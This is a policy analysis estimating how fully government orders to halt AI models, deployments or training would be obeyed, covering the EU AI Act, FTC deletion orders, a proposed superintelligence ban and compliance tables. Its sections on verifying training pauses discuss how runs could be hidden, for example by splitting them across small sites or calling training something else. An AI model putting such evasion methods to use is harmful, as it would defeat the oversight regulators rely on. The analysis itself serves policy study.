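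The word "request" is misleadingly mild here, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not carry out the measure up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* accordingly interprets Article 93 as a power to require a withdrawal. Because it is backed by a penalty, an Article 93 request is in this respect closer to a halt order than to the FDA's request to Sarepta, which carried no penalty.

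The fine is capped, however. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, which is 200 days of profit if the model earns it €3 million a day in Europe. A company that cared only about money might therefore keep the model running for longer than that, unless it feared further fines or the loss of its other European business. Fear of losing that business would probably be enough to stop a provider with many European customers, but it would matter much less to one like Clearview, which says it has none.

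The Commission's AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model that poses a systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Many cases would probably end this way, much as the June order against Anthropic did.

The power also works better on hosted models than on open-weight ones. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its further supply, and recalling it as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. The provider of a hosted model can do both with one action. The provider of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, but a recall would need everyone with a copy to act, and Article 93 is addressed only to providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more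 than a third of the computing used for the original.

National authorities are responsible for most products built on a model, and they are less ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission that they had set up the required single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高.

The Commission has so far used its new powers to request information. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He found the Office's approach to supervision very cooperative before August. No request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model had become public by early December. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday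 with a 36-person team*), which limits how many models it can examine. The small staff matters less for checking a withdrawal, because one person with an account can test whether a hosted model is still available.

### American orders to delete a model

American agencies have relied on laws written for other purposes, such as the export controls behind the June order. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has used settlements over the misuse of personal data to make companies destroy the models they built with that data.

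Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop face recognition software. The FTC accused it of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The final order in 2021 gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The company then had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury.

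The order did the company little harm because the company had already replaced the product it had to delete. It had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and renamed itself Paravision, and it said the face recognition model it released that September used no data from Ever's customers.

The second settlement, in 2022, was with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which made a weight-loss app for children. The government said they had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it.

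Nobody outside either company is known to have publicly confirmed that the models are gone. Confirming this would be difficult even for a diligent inspector, who can search a company's servers and read its records but can't prove that no copy of a model file exists elsewhere. A sworn statement makes somebody personally liable for a lie. It is likely to be effective where an employee who knows the truth might speak up and the model is worth less than the risk of lying. Both were probably true of Everalbum, so its case is weak evidence about how a company would respond to an order to destroy its best model.

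Later settlements went further. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face recognition system and the algorithms developed with them, and to direct third parties to do the same. The third-party requirement at least covers copies that may exist outside the company.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a much broader proposal on 23 September 2026. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

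The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, released before the bill's text, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

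The ban would extend to any system with one of six "precursor" traits. These include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The criminal penalties would cover both reckless and deliberate violations.

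The word "possess" extends the bill's reach the most. In the halts described so far, people who ended up with the product almost never had a legal duty to give it up. Under this bill, everybody with a copy of a forbidden model would have that duty. A large company would very likely comply, because its executives could go to prison and its employees would know what it had. Finding individuals with copies would be as hard as it is today. The new department, which would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, would have to verify deletion as the FTC did, but for files worth far more.

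People disagree about how many models the bill would stop immediately. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, concluded that it would therefore outlaw the leading companies' current models. Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems. Both can be right, since most AI products are not frontier models, but the companies would need to know which of their products the law covered. If *Reason* is right, the bill would be the broadest halt order ever given to the industry, but if "automate" is read narrowly, it might mostly affect models that don't exist yet.

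In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a bill would target research inside the companies, the part outsiders can observe least.

### Why a training pause is hard to observe

Stopping a training run is technically simple. Developers regularly save the partly trained model in case the hardware fails, so they can halt a run within minutes, lose little work, and later resume from the saved copy. Customers notice at once when a provider withdraws a service, but a training run has no customers to notice whether it has stopped.

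The chips that train a model can also run it for users, so a busy data centre may be doing either. The two kinds of work have also become more alike. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts a task many times and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that succeeded. Much of the computing goes into generating those attempts, which is the same calculation as answering a user.

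Large training runs leave physical traces. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days. On 100,000 chips it would last 29 days and draw about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips need less time and power. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI began publishing estimates of the largest AI data centres' power capacity, based on satellite images and permits. An outsider can therefore find the building and estimate how many chips it could hold, but can't tell from a photograph whether the chips are being used for training.

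*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways inspectors might verify compliance with such agreements at facilities with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Because the methods overlap, the failure of one would not ruin the system. The methods that use people need the least new hardware, so they could start first.

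Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed a much stricter system in November 2025. Their draft international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to monitor those above 10²². It would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. At the rate above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to do 10²² operations, so the chip limit is roughly consistent with the monitoring threshold. But 16 chips fill only two standard servers, and many universities and small companies own that many. A pause that covered only the largest runs would be far easier to check, though it would leave more research unrestricted.

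A pause within one country would be easier to verify than an international one, because a government can demand records and question staff under its own laws. Only a few companies train the largest models, and each run involves many people, some of whom would probably report a violation. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly endorsed the Sanders bill. The EU's AI Office already has a reporting tool for whistleblowers.

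An inspector with access to a company's internal evidence could learn more than any satellite could show. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A real pause should slow this improvement, though perhaps only after some months, since developers can also improve models they have already trained. The public would still have to trust the inspector. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

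## An estimate for AI pauses and shutdown mandates

Earlier halts provide enough evidence for a rough estimate for a halt to AI. The expected stopped share is again *q × s × c × (1 − w)*, where *q* is the chance that the order is still in force, *s* is the share of use held by addressees who stop, *c* is the share of their product that goes out of use, and *w* is the share of stopped use that workarounds bring back. The numbers below assume an order with no end date, addressed to companies that would rather not obey but have offices and customers in the country that issues it.

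Two of the five halts need a different base because nobody is using the product yet. For a pause on new deployments, the base is the use the withheld models would have had. For a pause on training, it is the computing that the forbidden runs would have used.

### The inputs

*q* starts out the same for all five halts. About two thirds of orders against popular products whose suppliers have money and loyal customers last a year, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 0.85. If an order still in force has the same chance of ending each month, a one-year *q* of 0.67 implies 0.97 for 30 days, 0.82 for six months (the square root of 0.67) and 0.45 for two years (0.67 squared).

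For one company's hosted model, the closest case is the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic carried out in under five hours, so *s* and *c* are close to 1. In June, *w* was about zero because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Mythos only to vetted American organizations, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, thinks Anthropic could now probably keep a US-only service running through a similar order. Foreigners could then borrow an American's account, so *w* would no longer be zero.

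The Pentagon's removal of Claude is the closest case to an order that organizations stop using a model built into their systems. Hardly anything had moved off Claude after a month, and about 90% had after a little over six months. *s* is 0.85 because some organizations don't know which model their software contains, as with the coding model Composer 2, which was built on a Chinese model.

A pause on new deployments across all the leading companies resembles two cases from 2026. OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6, and about five weeks after Ohio sent notices to ten prediction markets, half had obeyed or agreed to obey. AI companies need the federal government more than those prediction markets need Ohio, so *s* is 0.9. The obvious workaround is to ship a new model as an update to an old one, much as pharmacies added vitamin B12 to semaglutide in 2025. In the semaglutide market *w*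 was 0.6 or more, but that market had hundreds of sellers, and there are only a few leading AI companies.

The estimate for a shutdown mandate that includes open-weight models rests on the copies of WizardLM-2 that people reposted in 2024 and the two thirds of recalled cars that owners bring in for repair. A training pause has no close precedent. The nearest is Southwest's missed inspections before 2008, because only people inside the company could see the violation.

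Each cell gives a central value and a range. In the last column, the central value is the product of the other central values, and the range runs from the product of the four worst values to the product of the four best.

| Halt | Date | *s* | *c* | *w* | *q* | Expected stopped share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | 30 days | 0.98 (0.90–1) | 0.98 (0.90–1) | 0.02 (0–0.10) | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 91% (69–99%) |
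| | Six months | 0.98 (0.90–1) | 0.98 (0.90–1) | 0.05 (0–0.20) | 0.82 (0.71–0.92) | 75% (46–92%) |
| | Two years | 0.98 (0.90–1) | 0.98 (0.90–1) | 0.05 (0–0.20) | 0.45 (0.25–0.72) | 41% (16–72%) |
| Use of an integrated model | 30 days | 0.85 (0.60–0.95) | 0.20 (0.05–0.50) | 0.05 (0–0.20) | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 16% (2–47%) |
| | Six months | 0.85 (0.60–0.95) | 0.85 (0.60–0.95) | 0.10 (0–0.30) | 0.82 (0.71–0.92) | 53% (18–83%) |
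| | Two years | 0.85 (0.60–0.95) | 0.97 (0.90–1) | 0.10 (0–0.30) | 0.45 (0.25–0.72) | 33% (9–68%) |
| New deployments, all leading companies | 30 days | 0.90 (0.60–1) | 0.95 (0.80–1) | 0.10 (0–0.30) | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 75% (32–99%) |
| | Six months | 0.90 (0.60–1) | 0.95 (0.80–1) | 0.30 (0.10–0.60) | 0.82 (0.71–0.92) | 49% (14–83%) |
| | Two years | 0.90 (0.60–1) | 0.95 (0.80–1) | 0.40 (0.20–0.70) | 0.45 (0.25–0.72) | 23% (4–58%) |
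| Shutdown including open weights | 30 days | 0.89 (0.65–0.95) | 0.87 (0.70–0.95) | 0.10 (0.05–0.30) | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 68% (30–85%) |
| | Six months | 0.89 (0.65–0.95) | 0.95 (0.80–0.98) | 0.20 (0.05–0.50) | 0.82 (0.71–0.92) | 55% (18–81%) |
| | Two years | 0.89 (0.65–0.95) | 0.98 (0.85–1) | 0.35 (0.10–0.70) | 0.45 (0.25–0.72) | 26% (4–62%) |
| Training | 30 days | 0.90 (0.60–1) | 0.95 (0.80–1) | 0.05 (0–0.20) | 0.97 (0.94–0.99) | 79% (36–99%) |
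| | Six months | 0.90 (0.60–1) | 0.95 (0.80–1) | 0.20 (0.05–0.50) | 0.82 (0.71–0.92) | 56% (17–87%) |
| | Two years | 0.90 (0.60–1) | 0.95 (0.80–1) | 0.30 (0.10–0.70) | 0.45 (0.25–0.72) | 27% (4–65%) |

These ranges are judgments, though three inputs rest on counts or timings. For a hosted model, *s* and *c* rest on one order in June 2026. For an integrated model after six months, *c* rests on one Pentagon official's figure. The value of *q* rests on eight well-known orders, half of which still stood after a year, and was raised from 0.5 to 0.67 because reversed orders tend to be better known. Nobody has measured *w* for any halt to AI.

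### The shutdown mandate in full

Suppose a government orders the shutdown of a class of models that together handle 1,000 units of work a day. Developers and their resellers run 700 of these. Large firms and cloud customers run 240 on downloaded weights, and small firms and individuals run the other 60. This split is invented because download counts don't measure use. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 units over six months.

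| Who runs the models | Use before the order | Held by those who obey | Actually stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and resellers | 700 | 665 (95%) | 665 (all of it) |
| Large firms and cloud customers | 240 | 204 (85%) | 163 (80%) |
| Small firms and individuals | 60 | 18 (30%) | 13 (70%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 887 | 841 |

So *s* is 0.89, and *c* is 841/887, or 0.95. The large firms are slower than the developers because some of their models are part of bigger systems, which DoorDash said could take up to six months to change. Few small users get a letter, and none gets anything in return for deleting the file.

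Some of the 841 stopped units then come back, because customers who lose a hosted model can switch to a foreign website that runs the same banned weights, or to a domestic firm that never stopped. If a fifth of the use returns this way, 673 units stay stopped. With an 82% chance that the order still stands, the expected number of stopped units is 552, or 55%.

Open weights have a modest effect on this total. If they made up 60% of use instead of 30%, with small users accounting for a third of open-weight use, the total would fall from 55% to 46%. If no small user obeyed, it would fall by less than one percentage point.

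But the stopped share measures the volume of use, which can fall sharply while the danger remains. A government that wants to keep a model away from a few dozen people who would use it to build a weapon could stop 99% of use and still fail, because those people would be the last to delete their copies. For a government with that goal, the row for small firms and individuals matters most.

### Which input drives each result

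In the next table, one input at a time varies across its whole range while the others stay at their central values. Each cell shows which input changes the result most and by how much.

| Halt | 30 days | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | *s*, *c* or *w*: 84–93% | *q*: 65–84% | *q*: 23–66% |
| Use of an integrated model | *c*: 4–39% | *s* or *c*: 38–60% | *q*: 19–53% |
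| New deployments | *s*: 50–83% | *w*: 28–63% | *q*: 13–37% |
| Shutdown including open weights | *s*: 49–72% | *w*: 35–66% | *q*: 14–41% |
| Training | *s*: 53–88% | *w*: 35–67% | *q*: 15–43% |

For the three halts that cover a whole industry, the result depends first on whether companies stop, then on whether they find a way around the order, and finally on whether the order survives. After two years, *q* has the largest influence on all five halts, although *w* has nearly as much on the shutdown mandate and the training pause. This is partly because of the ranges chosen, since an input with a wide range always looks important. But another input would matter more after two years only if *q* were known far better than it is.

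### Published forecasts

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how well companies would obey an AI pause. Most forecasts are about whether one will happen:

- In a question opened in 2024, 85 forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause of all training runs above a certain size before 2026, according to Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024).
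- A prediction market put the chance at 13% that one of the major companies pauses any AI research for safety reasons before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. This is a much looser condition.
- Eighteen forecasters gave a 10% chance that the US government will have a formal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028, according to Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025).
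- The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has proposed a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, which it calls Plan A. It gives a 5–20% chance that something like it happens, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

These odds are relevant to *q*, since a government that is barely willing to order a halt may not keep it in place for long. They are weak evidence about *s* or *c*.

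One forecast directly addressed how long an order would last. In FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026), a forecaster predicted on 23 June, eleven days into the order, that Fable 5 would most likely return to Americans around 9 July. It returned on 1 July. The forecaster also considered four possible motives for the order and put the chance of an impasse lasting into 2027 at roughly 11% to 13% under each. Such an impasse would last more than six months, so this is close to a forecast of *q*, and it is far below the 0.82 in the table. The forecaster made one important error, predicting that foreigners would probably not get the model back in 2026, when they got it back the same day as Americans.

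The closest judgment to *w* for a training pause comes from the AI Futures Project, which thinks a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and moving fast enough to win in its scenario. That is lower than the 0.3 used here for two years, but the two figures measure different things, because a covert project can break the pause without winning.

### Does evidence from drugs and devices carry over?

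The argument for using it is that a drug maker and an AI company face the same decision, weighing the profit from continuing against the consequences of defying the regulator. Regulators also have to define the forbidden product in words, whether it is a vape or a model, and sellers can change the product until the definition no longer covers it.

The first argument against is legal. The FDA can suspend a vaccine's licence, as it did with Ixchiq in 2025, but AI companies in the United States hold no licence that anyone could suspend. So in June 2026 the government had to stretch an export rule, which gave Anthropic a serious legal argument that it chose not to use. Harm is also easier to show for a drug. Sarepta gave in on Elevidys in 2025 after three patients died, whereas an AI order may rest on harm that hasn't happened yet, and the company may sincerely believe it never will.

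Physical products also wear out, so recalled items gradually go out of use even if their owners never return them, but a file of model weights doesn't wear out. On the other hand, a provider can switch off a hosted model, while a drug maker can't remove recalled drugs from patients' homes.

The largest difference may be how quickly AI companies replace their products. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 within months of Mythos 5. An order that named only Mythos 5 would have covered very little use by the end of the year, even if everyone had obeyed it. The two-year figures therefore assume an order that also covers a model's successors.

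So medical evidence is a poor guide to *s* and *c* for a hosted model, and the AI cases are a better one. Medical evidence is more useful for *w* and *q*, which depend on customers and politicians.

### Objections, and a revised estimate

Governments don't choose their targets at random, so the halts on record may be the ones that were likely to work. The estimates avoid the worst of this bias by ignoring the FDA's 96% figure for recalls that makers start themselves. For AI, the bias could also run the other way. A separate forecast by FutureSearch gives a 12% chance that another leading developer gets a comparable order by the end of 2026 and a 30% chance by the end of 2027, partly because other developers cooperate before the government needs an order. If so, orders go to companies that have already refused something, as the government says Anthropic had. It isn't clear which bias is larger,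 so *s* for a hosted model stays at 0.98, but its lower end should be 0.8 instead of 0.9.

This objection is right. The June 2026 halt lasted 18 days. Governments have halted AI chat services six times while they waited for the company to make changes: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ChatGPT in Italy, Grok in three countries, and DeepSeek in South Korea. Five of the six halts were over within 30 days and the sixth within about eleven weeks. For an order of this type, *q* is more like 0.2 after 30 days, 0.1 after six months and 0.05 after two years. The companies obeyed, and the authorities got at least some of what they wanted. But because such halts end quickly, the June order is poor evidence of how long a company will stay stopped, though it is good evidence of how completely a company will stop. The revised table therefore separates orders that a company can satisfy with a few weeks' work from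 orders that it can't.

A long halt of the whole industry would cost far more than the June order did, which gives companies more reason to fight it. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. However, if every company had to stop, none would lose ground to a domestic rival. That may be why the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But endorsing a slowdown is easy when nobody has ordered one, and *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people trust the industry on this.

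For the three industry-wide halts, *s* should therefore fall to 0.8, its value if one of five equally large companies carried on. *q* should be set at 0.5 after a year, the lower end of the earlier range, which gives 0.94 after 30 days, 0.71 after six months and 0.25 after two years. American AI policy has also been unusually changeable, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called it volatile. Arms control has a mixed record. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

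Others would say that these figures are too pessimistic about training, because training needs large data centres that governments can watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find sites above that size, and that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the other 4.5 million probably belong to ordinary smaller buyers.

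A large training run would also be hard to hide because of the electricity it uses. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates the power a secret site would need, starting with 16 H100 chips. That is the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). With cooling, these chips draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. A single hidden site that trained a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years would need roughly 20,000 chips and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough power to disguise that.

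A company could split the run among hundreds of small sites, each drawing power through a larger business's meter. Parshall finds that in many such scenarios inspectors would need to make around 30,000 visits a year to find one, about as many as the US workplace safety agency makes now. As a precedent for this kind of search, the Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with the power its meters recorded and cut theft, mostly by cannabis growers, by more than 80%. But splitting a run is also hard. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

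All of this is about finding secret buildings, but it is easier to cheat inside a known one by calling a training run something else. Baker and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors will catch a violation only about as often as the weakest part of their system would, because a rational cheat looks for that part. Detecting a violation also doesn't stop it, as Nevada found with Kalshi. So *w* for training should fall only a little, from 0.2 to 0.15 after six months (with an upper end of 0.4) and from 0.3 to 0.25 after two years (with an upper end of 0.5).

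The last objection is that governments now depend on AI themselves. The estimate for integrated models already includes the seven months the Pentagon needed to remove Claude. For other halts, a dependent government would probably exempt itself. An exemption doesn't lower the stopped share, which counts only use that the order covers, but it does leave more AI running. If exempt government work were 20% of all use, stopping 75% of the rest would end only 60% of the total.

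Dependence on a product can also prolong a halt, because an organization that has spent months replacing a model won't necessarily switch back when the order lapses. The Pentagon kept moving off Claude after a court had voided one of its two designations, though NASA reportedly took up a new Anthropic model soon after an injunction suspended the civilian ban. If half of the replaced use doesn't return, *q* in the formula becomes *q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which is 0.725 after two years instead of 0.45.

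| Halt | 30 days | Six months | Two years | Six months, if still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model, complaint the company can fix | 19% (3–50%) | 9% (1–20%) | 5% (0–10%) | 91% |
| One hosted model, open-ended order | 91% (61–99%) | 75% (41–92%) | 41% (14–72%) | 91% |
| Use of an integrated model | 16% (2–47%) | 59% (19–89%) | 54% (15–90%) | 65% |
| New deployments, all leading companies | 64% (25–93%) | 38% (8–74%) | 11% (1–43%) | 53% |
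| Shutdown including open weights | 59% (22–84%) | 43% (10–77%) | 13% (1–48%) | 61% |
| Training | 68% (28–93%) | 46% (12–79%) | 14% (1–48%) | 65% |

The ranges for the three industry-wide halts use 0.5 to 0.95 for *s* and 0.25 to 0.75 for the one-year *q*. The range for integrated models assumes that 20% to 80% of replaced use does not return.

For an industry-wide pause, the central estimate is an 11% to 14% chance that a given unit of forbidden use is being stopped after two years. The estimate is low mainly because there is a 75% chance that the pause has ended by then, not because companies would ignore most of it. While the pause lasts, it has roughly a 50% chance of stopping each unit of use. A government that could guarantee the pause's survival would therefore stop about half of the forbidden activity, even with the same companies and the same workarounds.

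### Design choices that raise compliance

The designers of a halt can influence each of the four inputs. Companies stop sooner when they can't profit from delay. Kalshi left Utah in 2026, within a month of the state charging its founders, and Utah is also trying to take back the profits. Letting the authority act without a hearing also helps, as when California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars in 2016. Makena's makers had a right to a hearing and sold their drug for another two and a half years.

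An order should also reach all competitors on the same day. When the FDA denied vape makers' applications one by one from 2021, the firms that obeyed lost customers to those that didn't. A letter on an AI slowdown that Fortune (2026) reported in July asked for this, along with tools to verify that companies are slowing down.

Raising *c* requires that customers know what they are running and have a replacement ready. The State Department replaced Claude in its chatbot within days in 2026 because the chatbot already ran on several models. For copies that people hold themselves, the best precedent is Australia's rule on Takata airbags, under which owners couldn't register an unrepaired car but got the repair for free. An AI version might bar cloud companies from running the banned weights and offer their customers a permitted model at the same price. It wouldn't reach people who run a model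 on their own hardware.

Companies find fewer workarounds when an order defines a product by what it does rather than by its name or recipe. Congress closed the synthetic nicotine loophole in 2022 by extending tobacco law to nicotine from any source. An order on an AI model should also cover its successors and anything built on it, or companies will rename it. Exceptions should need approval from someone who isn't seeking to use the product, as England's mesh pause has required since 2018. When each doctor decided alone, as with cisapride in 1998, the exception covered nearly every patient.

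Whether to give notice is a harder choice. A few weeks' warning might have let Anthropic keep its American customers in June 2026, but it would also have let people the government wanted to exclude keep using the model. A government could reduce this problem by asking providers to build user checks in advance.

An order lasts longer if it can survive a court challenge, which the FDA's denials of flavoured vapes failed to do in August 2026. A statute written for AI would be safer than a borrowed export rule, but a president can decline to enforce even a valid statute, as happened with the TikTok law of 2024.

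The authority should also publish the conditions for ending the halt. Italy gave OpenAI a list of conditions in April 2023, and ChatGPT returned a little over two weeks later with most of them met. Publishing conditions lowers *q*, but it gives the company a better option than fighting. England's mesh pause had conditions too, but one was a national register that hospitals began filling in only in 2025, so surgeons who followed every rule are still waiting. When the halt ends, permission to use the technology should be open to those who obeyed. Brazil's 2003 measure let farmers plant modified soy only if they had saved seed from the illegal crop, which rewarded those who had broken the ban and gave others a reason to break the next one.
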